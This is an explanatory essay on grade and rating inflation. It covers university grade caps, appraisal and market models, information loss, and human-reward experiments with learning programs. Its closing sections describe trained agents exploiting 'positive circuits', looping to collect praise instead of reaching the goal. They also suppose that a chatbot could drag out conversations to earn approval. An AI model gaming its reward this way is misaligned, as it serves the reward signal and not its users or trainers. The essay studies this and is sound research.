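Universities have shared grade data, hoping that teachers or students would respond. Yale circulated figures to its faculty, and grades stayed high. Cornell began publishing each course's median grade in 1996. According to research that Butcher and colleagues cite, more students then chose leniently graded courses, and Cornell's grades rose faster than before.

In autumn 2004, Wellesley, a small women's college near Boston, capped the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students at 3.33, a B+. Professors with an unusually good class could exceed the cap and explain why in a letter. Economics and most science departments already complied, so economists studying the policy could compare them with the departments that had to change.

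Grades in the affected departments fell by about 0.17 points relative to the rest. Straight A's had made up about 29% of their grades, and a student's chance of getting one fell by 14 percentage points. Professors gave more B's instead, but hardly any more very low grades. The rule largely did what the college wanted, although averages later rose slightly above the limit.

Enrolment in the courses under the rule also fell by almost a fifth relative to other departments, and the number of majors fell by about 30%. These figures exaggerate the loss, because a student who moves from an affected department to an unaffected one lowers enrolment in the first and raises it in the second. Advanced courses, which the rule didn't cover, showed no such decline. Students evidently avoid strict graders, which makes it more believable that competition for enrolment led to leniency at Michigan.

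Black students' grades in the affected departments fell by 0.36 points, about twice the average drop, and grades fell by similar amounts for students with low entrance test scores. The economists think these differences already existed but were hidden because so many grades were near the top of the scale. If so, the college could now see who needed help. They acknowledge that the added pressure over grades may have made some students perform worse.

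Princeton set its target in the same year. A's there had risen from 30% of grades in 1974 to 48% in 2003, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly, and the university recommended that departments limit A's to 35% of grades. In 2014 a faculty committee concluded that people were treating the target as a quota. Its chair, the engineering professor Clarence Rowley, told WHYY that students were "intentionally not helping each other" for fear of losing an A to a classmate. Princeton's review found no measurable harm to graduates' competitiveness, according to Axios' *Harvard votes on limiting "A" grades*, but the faculty dropped the target that October.

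Rowley expected grades to go up only a little. Daniel Marlow, a physics professor, warned in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *About-Face on Grading?* that it would be "hard to avoid an upward drift" without a numerical target. Princeton's grades did rise, and two-thirds are now in the A range (Cipriano, 2026, *A's Are Rising at Princeton, With No Changes in Sight*). Grades rose at other universities too, so the repeal may account for only part of the increase.

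Wellesley limited the average grade and Princeton made a recommendation to departments, though Claybaugh's report describes both policies as caps on the number of A's in each course. Harvard's new rule does cap each course, which makes it stricter in form than either. In May 2026 the faculty voted 458 to 201 to limit A's to 20% of a class plus four, starting in autumn 2027. The extra four matter most in small classes. All five students in a class of five could get an A, as could six out of ten, but only 34 out of 150. The rule's designers expect A's to fall to about a third of letter grades, as in 2010.

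The faculty also voted 498 to 157 to base honours and prizes on students' average percentile rank in their courses instead of their grade average. The ranks won't appear on transcripts. Teachers can avoid the cap by grading a course only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The faculty voted 364 to 292 against adding a "satisfactory-plus" mark for outstanding work in those courses.

In a student survey that February, 85% of respondents opposed the cap. Richard Thomas, a classics professor, told Harvard Magazine that it would "breed cut-throat competition" in classes of 20 or fewer, where students ought to work together. Students' comments to the Princeton committee support that concern, although a Harvard class of 20 could still have eight A's. Other critics argue that a quota infringes academic freedom, or that it will disadvantage Harvard students when they apply to graduate school alongside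 people from universities that grade more generously. Princeton's review offers some reassurance about graduate admissions.

The cap may also just shift the crowding from A to A-minus, because teachers can still give an A-minus to everyone else. Supporters consider the unlimited A-minuses a sign of moderation and hope students will stop seeing an A-minus as a failure. Harvard will review the policy after three years.

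### Staff appraisals and the effect of stakes

Grades nearly always have consequences, so it is hard to find out how teachers would grade if there were none. Staff appraisals allow a more direct comparison, because managers sometimes rate employees to help decide pay or promotion, and sometimes only for a research project or to help employees improve.

The management researchers I. M. Jawahar and Charles Williams pooled 22 studies in *Where All the Children Are Above Average* (1997). They found that ratings that affected pay or promotion were about a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research or staff development, enough to move an employee from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The gap was larger among managers in real organisations than in laboratory studies, where the rater usually won't have to work with the person afterwards.

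Private ratings on the labour market also rose once they could affect freelancers' prospects. Low-stakes ratings aren't necessarily accurate, since a manager may fill in a form less carefully if nobody will act on it, but carelessness alone wouldn't make them consistently lower than high-stakes ones.

However, a gap of a third of a standard deviation is a difference in level, not a rise over time. Ratings keep rising only if the stakes grow, as they did for Harvard's teachers when evaluations became compulsory, or if raters keep pace with one another, as they did on the labour market.

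Promotion boards in the US Army rely heavily on officers' evaluation reports. Since 1997, the Army has tried to stop ratings from climbing by requiring senior officers to give the top rating to fewer than half of the officers they rate at each rank. This limits the share of top ratings, but senior officers still have the same reasons to be generous. A senior officer with three excellent captains can give the top rating to only one, and may be tempted to choose the captain who is next up for promotion over the one who did the best work.

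## Economic models of lenient rating and the information it destroys

Managers rate more generously when pay or promotion depends on the rating, so they evidently consider its consequences as well as the quality of the work. Economists have modeled this choice formally, which tests whether a plausible verbal explanation is logically consistent.

### The reflected-cost model

Filippas and colleagues imagine a labour market with two kinds of worker. A good worker does satisfactory work with probability qH, and a weak worker does so with a lower probability, qL. A share θ of the workers are good. In the economists' own illustration, qH is 0.8, qL is 0.2 and θ is one half, so half of all work turns out badly. Each round has three steps:

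1. Employers and workers pair up at random, and each employer sees whether the work is good or bad.
2. The employer leaves a good or a bad rating. Good work always gets a good rating, but an employer who received bad work can either report it or hide it.
3. In the next round, new employers see only the worker's latest rating. They work out how likely the worker is to be good and pay what they expect the work to be worth, counting satisfactory work as 1 and bad work as 0.

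If every employer is honest, 80% of workers with a good rating are good workers, and their expected output is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. 20% of workers with a bad rating are good, and their expected output is 0.32. The wage penalty for a bad rating is the difference, 0.36.

Let p be the share of employers who report bad work honestly, and k the share of all work that is bad. The penalty is then

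penalty = θ(1 − θ)(qH − qL)² / (k − pk²).

With the economists' numbers, the penalty is 0.09/(0.5 − 0.25p), which is 0.36 when all employers are honest, 0.24 when half are, and 0.18 when none are. A bad rating always follows bad work in this model, so the wage after one stays at 0.32 however many employers lie. The wage after a good rating falls from 0.68 to 0.50, the value of an average worker, because more good ratings go to workers who did badly.

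An employer who tells the truth gains a benefit, b, such as the satisfaction of being honest or recognition as a reliable reviewer. Filippas and colleagues cite Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond, who found strong evidence that people prefer telling the truth, even in games they play only once. Against this benefit, the employer weighs the reflected cost, which is the wage penalty multiplied by a number c that differs between employers. An employer hides a bad experience if

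b ≤ c × penalty.

The economists introduce c as the fraction of the worker's loss that comes back to the employer. But in their illustration c is often well above 1, so it is easier to think of it as how much the worker's loss matters to the employer. One reason it matters is pressure from workers. In a survey described in *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), 20% of the platform's employers had felt pressure to leave a better public rating.

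### Where honesty settles

An employer stays honest if c is less than b divided by the penalty. But the penalty depends on how many other employers are honest, so the market settles only when the share of employers who are honest equals the share who want to be. If F(x) is the share of employers whose c is below x, this equilibrium condition is

p = F(b/penalty).

In one case from the economists' illustration, b is 1 and c follows a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. If everyone were honest, the penalty would be 0.36, and only the roughly 1% of employers with c below about 2.8 would want to stay honest. If nobody were honest, the penalty would be 0.18, and 71% would want to tell the truth. The share who are honest equals the share who want to be at 34%, where the penalty is about 0.22. At that point 83% of ratings are good, although half the work is bad.

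The economists also describe how a market might get there. All employers start out honest, and in each round only those who have just received bad work reconsider. In this example, honesty falls from 100% to 51%, then to 35% and 34%, while the share of good ratings rises from 50% to 75%, 82% and 83%. The labour market's ratings also rose fastest at the beginning, but this is only weak support for the model because many processes start fast and level off. The model also doesn't explain why employers would start out honest.

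In the model, ratings are more inflated when c is high relative to b. If the average c is 2.5 times b, about 80% of employers are honest in equilibrium. If it is 7.5 times b, about 2% are. Filippas and colleagues place Yelp near the honest end of this range and Uber near the dishonest end. Yelp reviewers write about businesses and may take pride in helping other customers, which raises b. Uber passengers have sat in a car with the person they are rating, which raises c. Filippas and colleagues didn't measure b or c on either platform, and they already knew that product ratings are more spread out than ratings of people, so the comparison illustrates the model more than it tests it.

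Some reasons for lenient rating don't fit the formula. *The Star Rating Nobody Wants to Leave*, a Foster School of Business article on Francesca Valsesia's research, reports that a critical rating felt less damning to reviewers if they had first written something positive. These reviewers seem to worry about looking unkind, and that worry need not grow with the worker's lost wages.

### Does a bad rating become costlier?

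Filippas and colleagues describe inflation as a spiral in which a low score hurts more as other ratings rise, but in their basic model the penalty shrinks as honesty falls. This makes hiding bad work less tempting and slows the decline in honesty. In the example above, honesty would have fallen to about 1% if the penalty had stayed at 0.36.

An appendix to the paper brings the two accounts closer together by assuming that some work is disastrous, that only weak workers produce it, and that employers always report it. As employers stop reporting ordinary bad work, disasters make up a larger share of the remaining bad ratings. The chance that a worker with a bad rating is a good worker therefore falls from 20% towards zero, and the wage after a bad rating falls with it.

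However, good ratings also keep losing value. The penalty depends on the gap between the probability that a worker with a good rating is good and the probability that a worker with a bad rating is good. If a tenth of weak workers' jobs are disasters, the gap is 60 percentage points when all employers are honest. It shrinks to about 41 when a quarter are honest, then widens to 53 as the last honest reports of ordinary bad work disappear. A spiral is therefore possible late in the process, but not at the start.

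With these worker qualities, the penalty ends up higher than it began only if disasters make up more than a third of weak workers' jobs. The appendix assumes disasters are rarer than weak workers' satisfactory jobs, which here means less than a fifth of their jobs. The model also has only two ratings, so it can't represent the most plausible part of the verbal account, that four stars gradually turn from praise into criticism.

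### Schools that inflate grades to help their students

Schools have a different reason for leniency, because their grades help their students find jobs. *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2007) models a school that knows how good its students are and employers who see only the grades. Some years are strong and others weak, and employers can't tell whether many A's mean a strong year or generous grading. In a weak year, the school can give as many A's as in a strong one, which raises the wages of some mediocre students. But employers know the school has a reason to do this, so they trust the A's less, and good students' wages fall.

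The model assumes that the school cares more about its good students' wages than its mediocre students' wages, by a factor R. If π is the probability of a strong year, and φF and φU are the shares of good students in strong and weak years, the school inflates its grades in a weak year with probability

π/(1 − π) × φF/φU × 1/(R − 1),

or always, if this comes to more than 1. Suppose 40% of years are strong, 60% of students are good in a strong year and 40% in a weak one, and R is 4. The school then inflates in a third of weak years. Employers who see 60% A's conclude that there is a two-thirds chance of a strong year, and they pay A students 89% of the premium that a student known to be good would earn.

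At that wage, the school neither gains nor loses by inflating grades. In a weak year with 100 students, inflation costs each of the 40 good students 11% of the premium and gives 20 mediocre students 89% of it. The school gives a good student's loss four times the weight of a mediocre student's gain, so the total loss and gain are about equal. If the school inflated more often, employers would pay A students less, and the school would do better by grading honestly.

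A school with more strong years inflates more, because employers are more willing to believe its A's. In the example, if half of all years were strong, the school would inflate in half of the weak ones. Chan and colleagues think this could explain why complaints about high grades so often concern elite universities, though they say the claim needs proper testing. They also expect less inflation in physics than in sociology, because employers can more easily detect an undeserved grade in physics and the department's reputation would suffer more.

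Inflation can also spread between schools. If student quality tends to rise and fall together at two schools, many A's at one make employers more willing to believe that the other also has strong students that year. The second school can then inflate its grades more convincingly.

The school loses by inflating grades. Its good students earn less in strong years, and inflation brings no net gain in weak ones. The school would be better off if it could commit to honest grading, which is an argument for binding rules. A cap on A's is a blunt version of such a rule, because in a strong year it would also deny A's to students who deserved them.

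Chan and colleagues set out to explain why grades are too high, not why they keep rising. They suggest that grades could rise if universities became more concerned with placing all their graduates and the disincentive to dishonesty didn't grow to match. Their model also treats teaching quality as fixed. A column on VoxEU argues that schools free to grade strategically have more reason to invest in education, and that employers could end up better off than under fully informative grades.

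### Why ratings both rise and bunch

Even a manager who wants to be accurate may give ratings that are both too high and too similar. Golman and Bhatia (2012) explain this in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression* by assuming only that the manager has imperfect evidence and feels worse about rating someone too low than too high.

In their example, employees' true competence averages 50 with a standard deviation of 8. The manager, Alice, sees each employee's performance, which also depends on luck. The luck has a standard deviation of 6. She considers underrating someone six times as bad as overrating them by the same amount. She sees a performance of 60 from Barry and 40 from Bob.

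Alice knows that 64% of the variation in performance comes from competence, since 8²/(8² + 6²) = 0.64. Her best estimates are therefore closer to the average than the performance she saw, at 56.4 for Barry and 43.6 for Bob. She then adds 5.1 points to each estimate so that each rating has a six-in-seven chance of not being too low. Barry gets 61.5 and Bob 48.7. Her average rating across all her staff is 55.1, and she rates about 79% of them above the true average of 50.

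Alice compresses her ratings out of sensible caution about luck and inflates them because she fears being unfair. Both effects increase when her evidence is poorer and disappear if she can observe competence exactly. Golman and Bhatia therefore recommend clearer criteria for appraisals. They cite a field study by Jasmijn Bol, who found more bias where information was hard to gather and managers had close relationships with employees.

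Compression also weakens the incentive to work. An extra point of performance raises Alice's rating by only 0.64 points, so employees whose pay depends on ratings gain less from extra effort. An employer can offset generally generous ratings by lowering the rest of the pay package.

Someone who knows Alice's habits can also undo her adjustments. Subtracting 55.1 from Barry's rating and dividing by 0.64 gives 10, so his performance was 10 points above average. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026), a paper on online reviews, makes the general point that a reader who knows the new scale may learn just as much from bunched scores.

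The correction fails if Alice protects some employees more than others, or if her scale has a maximum. If the scale stopped at 55, about half her staff would tie at the top. Filippas and colleagues compare ratings with prices: the price of a sandwich can rise from $0.50 to $12, but not if prices are capped at $1.

*Suspicious Perfection* (2026) analyses the same problem for sellers who can manipulate their own ratings at a cost. As the reward for a top rating grows without limit, almost every seller displays one, and the value of the information falls to zero. The second-highest rating still means what it would without manipulation, so it can be more credible than a perfect score, although hardly any sellers still display it. Buyers can discount the top rating correctly on average, but they can't tell which top-rated sellers deserve it.

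### Measuring the loss in bits

Information theory offers a way to measure what lenient ratings destroy. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an event has probability x, the uncertainty about whether it will happen is

h(x) = −x log₂(x) − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

This is 1 bit when x is one half, and 0 when the outcome is certain.

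Suppose, as in the reflected-cost model, that half of all work is bad, that raters report a share p of the bad work, and that good work always gets a good rating. Bad ratings then make up a share p/2 of the total, so the uncertainty about which rating will appear is h(p/2). Some of this uncertainty has nothing to do with the work. Even someone who knows that the work was bad can't be sure whether the rater will report it, which adds h(p) in half of all cases. Subtracting this leaves the information that a rating carries about the work:

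information = h(p/2) − ½h(p).

For p = 0.5, this is h(0.25) − ½h(0.5) = 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits. For p = 0.1, it is h(0.05) − ½h(0.1) = 0.286 − 0.234 = 0.05 bits.

| Share of bad work reported | Share of ratings that are bad | Chance that work with a good rating was bad | Information per rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0% | 1 bit |
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 0.31 bits |
| 34% (the equilibrium above) | 17% | 40% | 0.20 bits |
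| 10% | 5% | 47% | 0.05 bits |

The information falls faster than honesty does. When raters hide half of the bad work, more than two-thirds of the information is gone.

A bad rating nevertheless remains as informative as ever. Before seeing any rating, a reader thinks the work is equally likely to be good or bad. Only bad work receives a bad rating, so a bad rating tells the reader for certain that the work is bad. It therefore provides a full bit of information, even when only 5% of ratings are bad. A good rating in the same market raises the chance that the work is good from 50% to only about 53%, which is worth about 0.002 bits. The five bad ratings in every 100 thus provide nearly all of the information.

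This depends on raters never giving good work a bad rating. Suppose carelessness or spite leads them to do so 2% of the time. If they report all bad work, 98% of bad ratings are still correct, and the average information falls only to 0.93 bits. If they report just a tenth of it, one bad rating in six is a mistake, and the information falls from 0.05 bits to 0.02. Leniency makes a rating system more vulnerable to errors because there are fewer correct bad ratings to outweigh the mistaken ones.

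Employers usually want to know about the worker, not just one piece of work, and a single rating reveals less about the worker than about the work. With the model's qualities of 0.8 and 0.2, an honest rating carries 0.28 bits about whether the worker is good. If raters report only a tenth of bad work, a rating carries about 0.015 bits.

The share of good ratings doesn't show how much information has been lost. For example, two markets could both have 95% good ratings. In the first, 5% of the work is bad and raters report all of it, so a rating carries 0.29 bits of information about quality and a good rating guarantees good work. In the second, half the work is bad and raters report a tenth of it, so a rating carries 0.05 bits and a good rating is only weak evidence of good work.

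## Experiments in which people reward a learning machine

In several experiments, people who trained a computer program gave it far more positive than negative reward, a tendency researchers call reward positivity. This is unexpected under the reflected-cost model, in which employers hide bad work because an honest rating would lower someone's wages. A program has no wages to lose, so the people training it should have little reason to be generous.

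### Teaching a robot to bake

In an early experiment, 18 people tried to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake in a video game (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, 2006). The robot had to mix flour and eggs in a bowl, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. It began by trying actions more or less at random. The trainers couldn't tell it what to do and could only send it rewards between +1 and −1, by dragging the mouse up or down to fill a box with green or red. The trainers earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the task the robot could later do alone. All but one managed to teach it.

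On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports that 16 of the 18 trainers gave mostly positive rewards even in the first quarter of the session, when the robot was usually at its worst. This counts against the explanation Thomaz and her colleagues first suspected, that the robot had improved and earned more praise.

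Thomaz and colleagues think the trainers may have been trying to motivate the robot, as they would a child or a pet. Several trainers said in interviews that they expected it to learn better from positive feedback. Another possibility is that trainers felt ignored when the robot didn't visibly react to negative rewards, and stopped giving them because they seemed useless.

Some of the positive rewards may also have been instructions. Trainers could attach a reward to an object by clicking on it, and 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. The robot had done nothing with these objects yet, so the trainers probably meant "use this next". Such a message is naturally positive, whatever the trainer thinks of the robot's work so far.

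Knox and Stone found an even stronger tendency in data from two earlier experiments, in which 27 people had trained a program to play the video game Tetris and 19 had trained one to drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers produced programs that cleared fewer than ten lines a game, and many of these averaged less than one. All eight had still given more reward than punishment.

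These results show generous rewards but not feedback inflation, because nobody showed that the same behaviour earned higher rewards over time.

### Why praise can teach a machine to go in circles

The effect of all this praise depends on how far ahead the program looks. Programmers control this with a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much a future reward counts today. A program that expects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on values them at

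r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count, from only the next reward at 0 to all rewards equally at 1. If γ is below 1, a constant reward r at every step forever is worth r/(1 − γ). For example, if a robot can walk in a loop that earns 0.5 per step and γ is 0.99, the loop is worth 0.5/0.01 = 50.

Many tasks end when the learner reaches a goal, and so do the rewards. Knox and Stone call a loop that earns a net positive reward each time round a positive circuit. Suppose a robot can either circle for 0.5 a step or set off on a ten-step route to the goal, which earns 1 a step and doesn't let it turn back. This invented example gives the following values:

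| Discount factor | Value of circling | Value of going to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 9.6 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 10 |

The trainer gives twice as much reward for the correct route as for the loop, but a robot that plans far enough ahead will still choose the loop.

Uniform leniency can therefore do harm in a task with many steps, even though it doesn't change the order of single answers. Suppose a strict trainer gives −1 for every step and γ is 1. A 10-step route to the goal then earns −10 and a 20-step route earns −20, so the robot takes the shorter one. If a lenient trainer adds 1.5 to every reward, the routes earn 5 and 10, and the robot takes the longer one because it collects the extra reward more times.

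To test whether real trainers create positive circuits, Knox and Stone returned to the data from the simulated car, which must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. For each of the 19 trainers, they built a model that predicted the trainer's rewards. They then used each model to train a new program at various discount factors, with 4,000 attempts of at most 400 steps each.

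With γ at 1, none of the 19 programs reached the top in any of its last 500 attempts. With γ at 0.99, 18 of them failed in the same way. Yet all 19 collected more predicted reward per attempt with γ at 1 than with γ at 0. The researchers watched five of the failing programs, and each repeated roughly the same circuit until time ran out. The programs often drove well at first and got worse with further training.

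The 19 people had originally trained a program with γ set to 0, which responded only to the reward it expected next. They never saw the car go in circles and might have changed their rewards if they had.

### Training with a live audience

Knox and Stone next had people train programs that used different discount factors from the start. The trainers, recruited online, taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. They pressed one key to reward the robot and another to punish it. The researchers excluded unusable sessions, which left 42 trainers divided among five discount factors.

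The robots succeeded less often as the discount factor rose, but the trainers also rewarded them differently. All trainers gave more positive than negative reward when the discount factor was 0, while most gave more negative than positive when it was 0.99 or 1. At each discount factor, the robots that never reached the water had received a more positive balance of reward than all those that did. One trainer, whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9, reported that "only [the punishment] key stroke worked".

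Trainers can evidently become stricter when generous feedback doesn't work, but 35 of the 42 reward models still contained at least one positive circuit, including half of those from trainers whose feedback was mostly negative. To avoid the problem completely, a trainer must ensure that no loop anywhere in the maze brings a net gain, which is difficult for someone who is just trying to encourage a robot in the right direction.

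Knox and Stone got better results when they sent the robot back to the start each time it reached the water and let it count the rewards it expected to earn afterwards. Reaching the goal then no longer ended the praise. In a continuing task like this, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. Among 107 new trainers, success was about equally common at all discount factors below 1.

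The far-sighted robots also seemed to learn where the water was, while the others mostly learned a sequence of moves. The researchers took robots that had already learned the route and started them from each of ten cells off the route. With γ at 0.99, 18 of 19 found the water from all ten cells. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of those 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 with γ at 0.9 and none at lower values. Setting γ to 0 is a simple way to avoid positive circuits, but the trainer then has to teach every step.

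These robots could recalculate the value of every cell in the maze many times a second, which is impossible in a large task. When Knox and Stone used a program that mostly updated the cells near the robot, the robot took an average of 272 steps to first reach the water, compared with 93 with the original program. They suspect that generous rewards were again part of the problem. Unvisited cells started with a value of zero, so after some praise, the familiar cells had higher values than the unexplored ones. With this program, the continuing task produced no more success overall than the one that ended at the water.

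The last experiment added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water was. Until then, a trainer could have succeeded by punishing every step, because reaching the water was the only way to make the punishment stop. A robot trained that way would now jump into the pit. All the robots had a discount factor of 0.99. The combination of a continuing task and full recalculation again did best, though not all the differences were statistically significant.

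When the task ended at the water or the pit, however, the program that updated only nearby cells did better than the one that recalculated everything. Knox and Stone think it did better because it was less likely to find the positive circuits. A learner that is better at maximising a faulty reward can be worse at the task its trainer intended, which is also the danger of optimising strongly against a reward model.

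### Rewards as messages

All the programs that went in circles treated reward as something to collect, but their trainers may have meant it as a comment on what the programs were doing. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019) that people use reward in this way. For example, an owner who gives a dog a biscuit for walking along the path towards the house probably means "that's the right way", but a dog that only wants biscuits could keep walking back and forth along the path to get more.

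Psychologists asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a garden path to a house without stepping on the flowerbeds. Each dog made one move, and the trainer responded on a scale that ran from an electric shock through scolding, doing nothing and praise to "a few delicious treats". The trainers also judged whether a dog would find combinations of these responses worthwhile, such as two scoldings followed by three praises. By their own judgements, 36 of the 39 had created at least one positive circuit, a loop of moves that gave a dog more reward than punishment.

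The trainers' average response was −0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1, so rewards and punishments were about equal. This is the clearest evidence against a general bias towards praise. In this experiment, the trainers saw each possible move once, including all the wrong ones, and had to drag a slider before they could continue. In the kitchen game and the maze, trainers could say nothing when the learner made a mistake, so some of the imbalance in those experiments may come from mistakes that got no response.

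Even when feedback is neutral on average, a learner can collect net positive reward by moving in a loop. In one six-step loop through the garden, the dog would have received praise for the correct moves and punishment for the wrong ones, but its total reward would have averaged +1.20.

In a further experiment, Ho and colleagues had 180 people train dogs that actually learned from the feedback. Some dogs learned to maximise their rewards, while others treated each reward as evidence about what the trainer wanted. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the second kind reliably learned to go into the house, while the reward-maximising dogs stayed outside and kept receiving praise.

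Ho and colleagues found that trainers didn't reduce their rewards for correct moves when a dog exploited those rewards, and gave slightly more to the dogs that were best at planning how to earn them. Knox and Stone's trainers became mostly negative when their robots looked far ahead. These findings can both be true because Knox and Stone measured the overall balance of reward, while Ho and colleagues measured the reward for correct moves along the path. A trainer can keep praising every correct move and still become more negative overall if the learner makes more wrong moves or the trainer punishes them more often.

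### What silence means

A trainer who praises every correct action and ignores every mistake gives only positive reward without misjudging anything. In *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014), Loftin, Peng and colleagues studied how often people train this way. Their participants taught a virtual dog to chase away rats that appeared from different directions. The researchers classified each training session by whether the trainer responded to most correct actions and whether the trainer responded to most mistakes.

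In the first two studies, which included many people who had trained dogs, trainers mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes in 125 of 227 sessions. In 93 sessions they responded to both, and in only 6 did they mostly punish mistakes and ignore correct actions. Among 211 people recruited online for a third study, responding to both was by far the most common approach, but sessions with mostly rewards outnumbered those with mostly punishments by 59 to 4.

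A program can learn from a trainer's silence if it has a model of the trainer's habits. Suppose a trainer says nothing after 10% of correct actions and 90% of mistakes. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong, silence means there is a 90% chance that it was wrong. If the trainer has the opposite habits, silence means the action was probably right. A program that records silence as zero reward misses this information in both cases. Missing ratings on eBay can be informative in the same way.

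Silence can't fully explain why rewards skew positive. In the Tetris data, even trainers whose programs hardly ever did anything useful rewarded them often. These trainers may have been rewarding small signs of progress, in which case the same action should earn less reward once the program has improved.

### Praise for improvement

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) told each participant that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at walking to a target without crossing certain cells. The dog behaved accordingly in the first two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden cells but wasn't the shortest.

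The researchers compared the ratings for the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 to +50. The average was +9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after alright behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. The last two averages weren't reliably different, but both were clearly below the first. People praised the step when it improved on the earlier behaviour and criticised it otherwise.

In this experiment, people who had seen the dog do better gave the same step a lower rating. Raising standards as the learner improves is the opposite of the inflation seen in the online labour market, where the same quality of work earned higher ratings over the years.

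MacGlashan and colleagues propose that this kind of feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage. It is the long-run value of an action minus the average value of what the learner currently does in that situation:

advantage = value of the action − average value of current behaviour.

Suppose a dog can take three actions, worth 1, 2 and 3. While the dog nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about 2 − 1 = 1 and deserves praise. Once the dog nearly always takes the best action, the middle action has an advantage of about 2 − 3 = −1 and deserves criticism. The best action then has an advantage close to zero, so a trainer can stop praising it.

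Their learning method, COACH, uses feedback in this way. It makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, rather than building a model of future rewards. It also works well when a trainer is uniformly lenient. If the trainer adds the same amount to the feedback for every action available in a situation, the extra adjustments cancel out on average, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely. The researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours.

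But the method doesn't correct selective leniency. A trainer who gives extra praise for one action still makes that action more likely, whether or not it is good.

### Guilt and politeness towards machines

A program can't respond to negative feedback by retaliating or refusing further work, and *Can chatbots teach us how to behave* (2025), an article on AI assistants, treats it as obvious that an insult doesn't hurt the assistant. But a trainer could still feel guilty, even if the machine doesn't suffer. Thomaz and colleagues suggested that people may have felt bad about giving the kitchen robot negative rewards.

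If guilt were important, people should be kinder to a learner that looks able to suffer. In their third study, Loftin and colleagues made the same learning program look like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. People used mostly rewards and few punishments in 14% of sessions with the dog, 10% with the robot, 9% with the snake and 12% with the arrow. They were about as lenient with the arrow as with the animals, and the differences between the dog and the robot, and between the snake and the arrow, weren't statistically significant. There was weak evidence that people without dog-training experience were more reluctant to punish the dog than the robot.

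An experiment with virtual dogs on a garden path provides similar evidence. Ho and colleagues repeated their first experiment with two versions of the scale, one where the worst response was an electric shock and one where it was a harsh scolding. People who felt guilty about hurting the dog should have used the shock scale more gently, but the researchers detected no difference in the ratings. All the participants knew the dogs weren't real, so the experiment is a reasonable guide to how people treat programs, though a poor one to how they treat animals.

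People might still be generous out of politeness, even when there is no harm to avoid. Reeves and Nass (1996) write that "people are polite to those who ask questions about themselves" and claim that the same rule applies to computers. In *Are people polite to computers*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) describe an experiment in which 30 people worked with a text-based computer and then evaluated it. Some answered on the same computer, some on an identical one and some on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more favorably than the others did.

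This result has not held up well. FORRT's replication database entry, *Are People Polite to Computers*, lists one attempt, from 2020, in which Benedikt Leichtmann and Verena Nitsch tested the same idea with a robot, but their data didn't support it. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated a 1994 experiment behind the wider theory that people treat computers as social beings and found that participants no longer did. Heyselaar suggests that the theory may hold only while a technology is new.

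Even in earlier years, people seem to have made less effort for computers than for each other. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants tried harder to engage or appease an interviewer they thought was human than one they thought was a computer.

*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that people will still respond socially to chatbots, because chatbots are newer than desktop computers and much better at conversation. The evidence so far is mixed. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* closely repeated a 2019 study of chatbots with a conversational tone. It reproduced only some of the original effects, and these were generally smaller. *One size fits all* (2026) found that people were less considerate towards robots than towards other humans.

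None of this directly tests whether people give chatbots inflated ratings. In *Mind your manners*, Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025) ran an experiment with 1,684 participants on politeness towards AI and people, but someone can say "please" to a chatbot and still give its answer a thumbs-down. A modern version of the 1999 experiment would have people rate the same answer either in the chat or on a separate page unconnected to the chatbot. If the ratings in the chat were higher, politeness would be a likely cause.

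Guilt is a weak explanation for reward positivity. Three other explanations fit the evidence better: trainers want to encourage the learner, they use rewards as instructions, and they stay silent after mistakes. None of these requires the trainer to believe that a bad mark does harm.

### From mazes to language models

In the usual form of RLHF, raters judge one complete answer to one prompt. The answer normally gets a single score at the end, so the model can't accumulate reward word by word by delaying its conclusion. This is much like training with γ at 0. Knox and Stone note that, at this setting, learning from reward reduces to predicting the trainer's response to the next action, with no need to plan for later rewards.

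Positive circuits are therefore not a problem for a model trained on single answers, but they could return if a developer trained a chatbot to maximise its total approval over a whole conversation. Suppose a user gives 0.5 for every pleasant reply. A chatbot that solves the user's problem in two replies earns 1, while one that takes ten replies earns 5. The same could happen with a program that carries out long tasks and receives approval for each apparent sign of progress.

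A developer could avoid this by rewarding the result instead of the steps. In simulations, Ho and colleagues tried a trainer that gave a high reward only when the dog entered the house by the path, and punished it for stepping into the garden or walking backwards. Every type of learner they tested could eventually learn the task from this feedback. But somebody then has to judge the result, and judging it too leniently would cause other problems.

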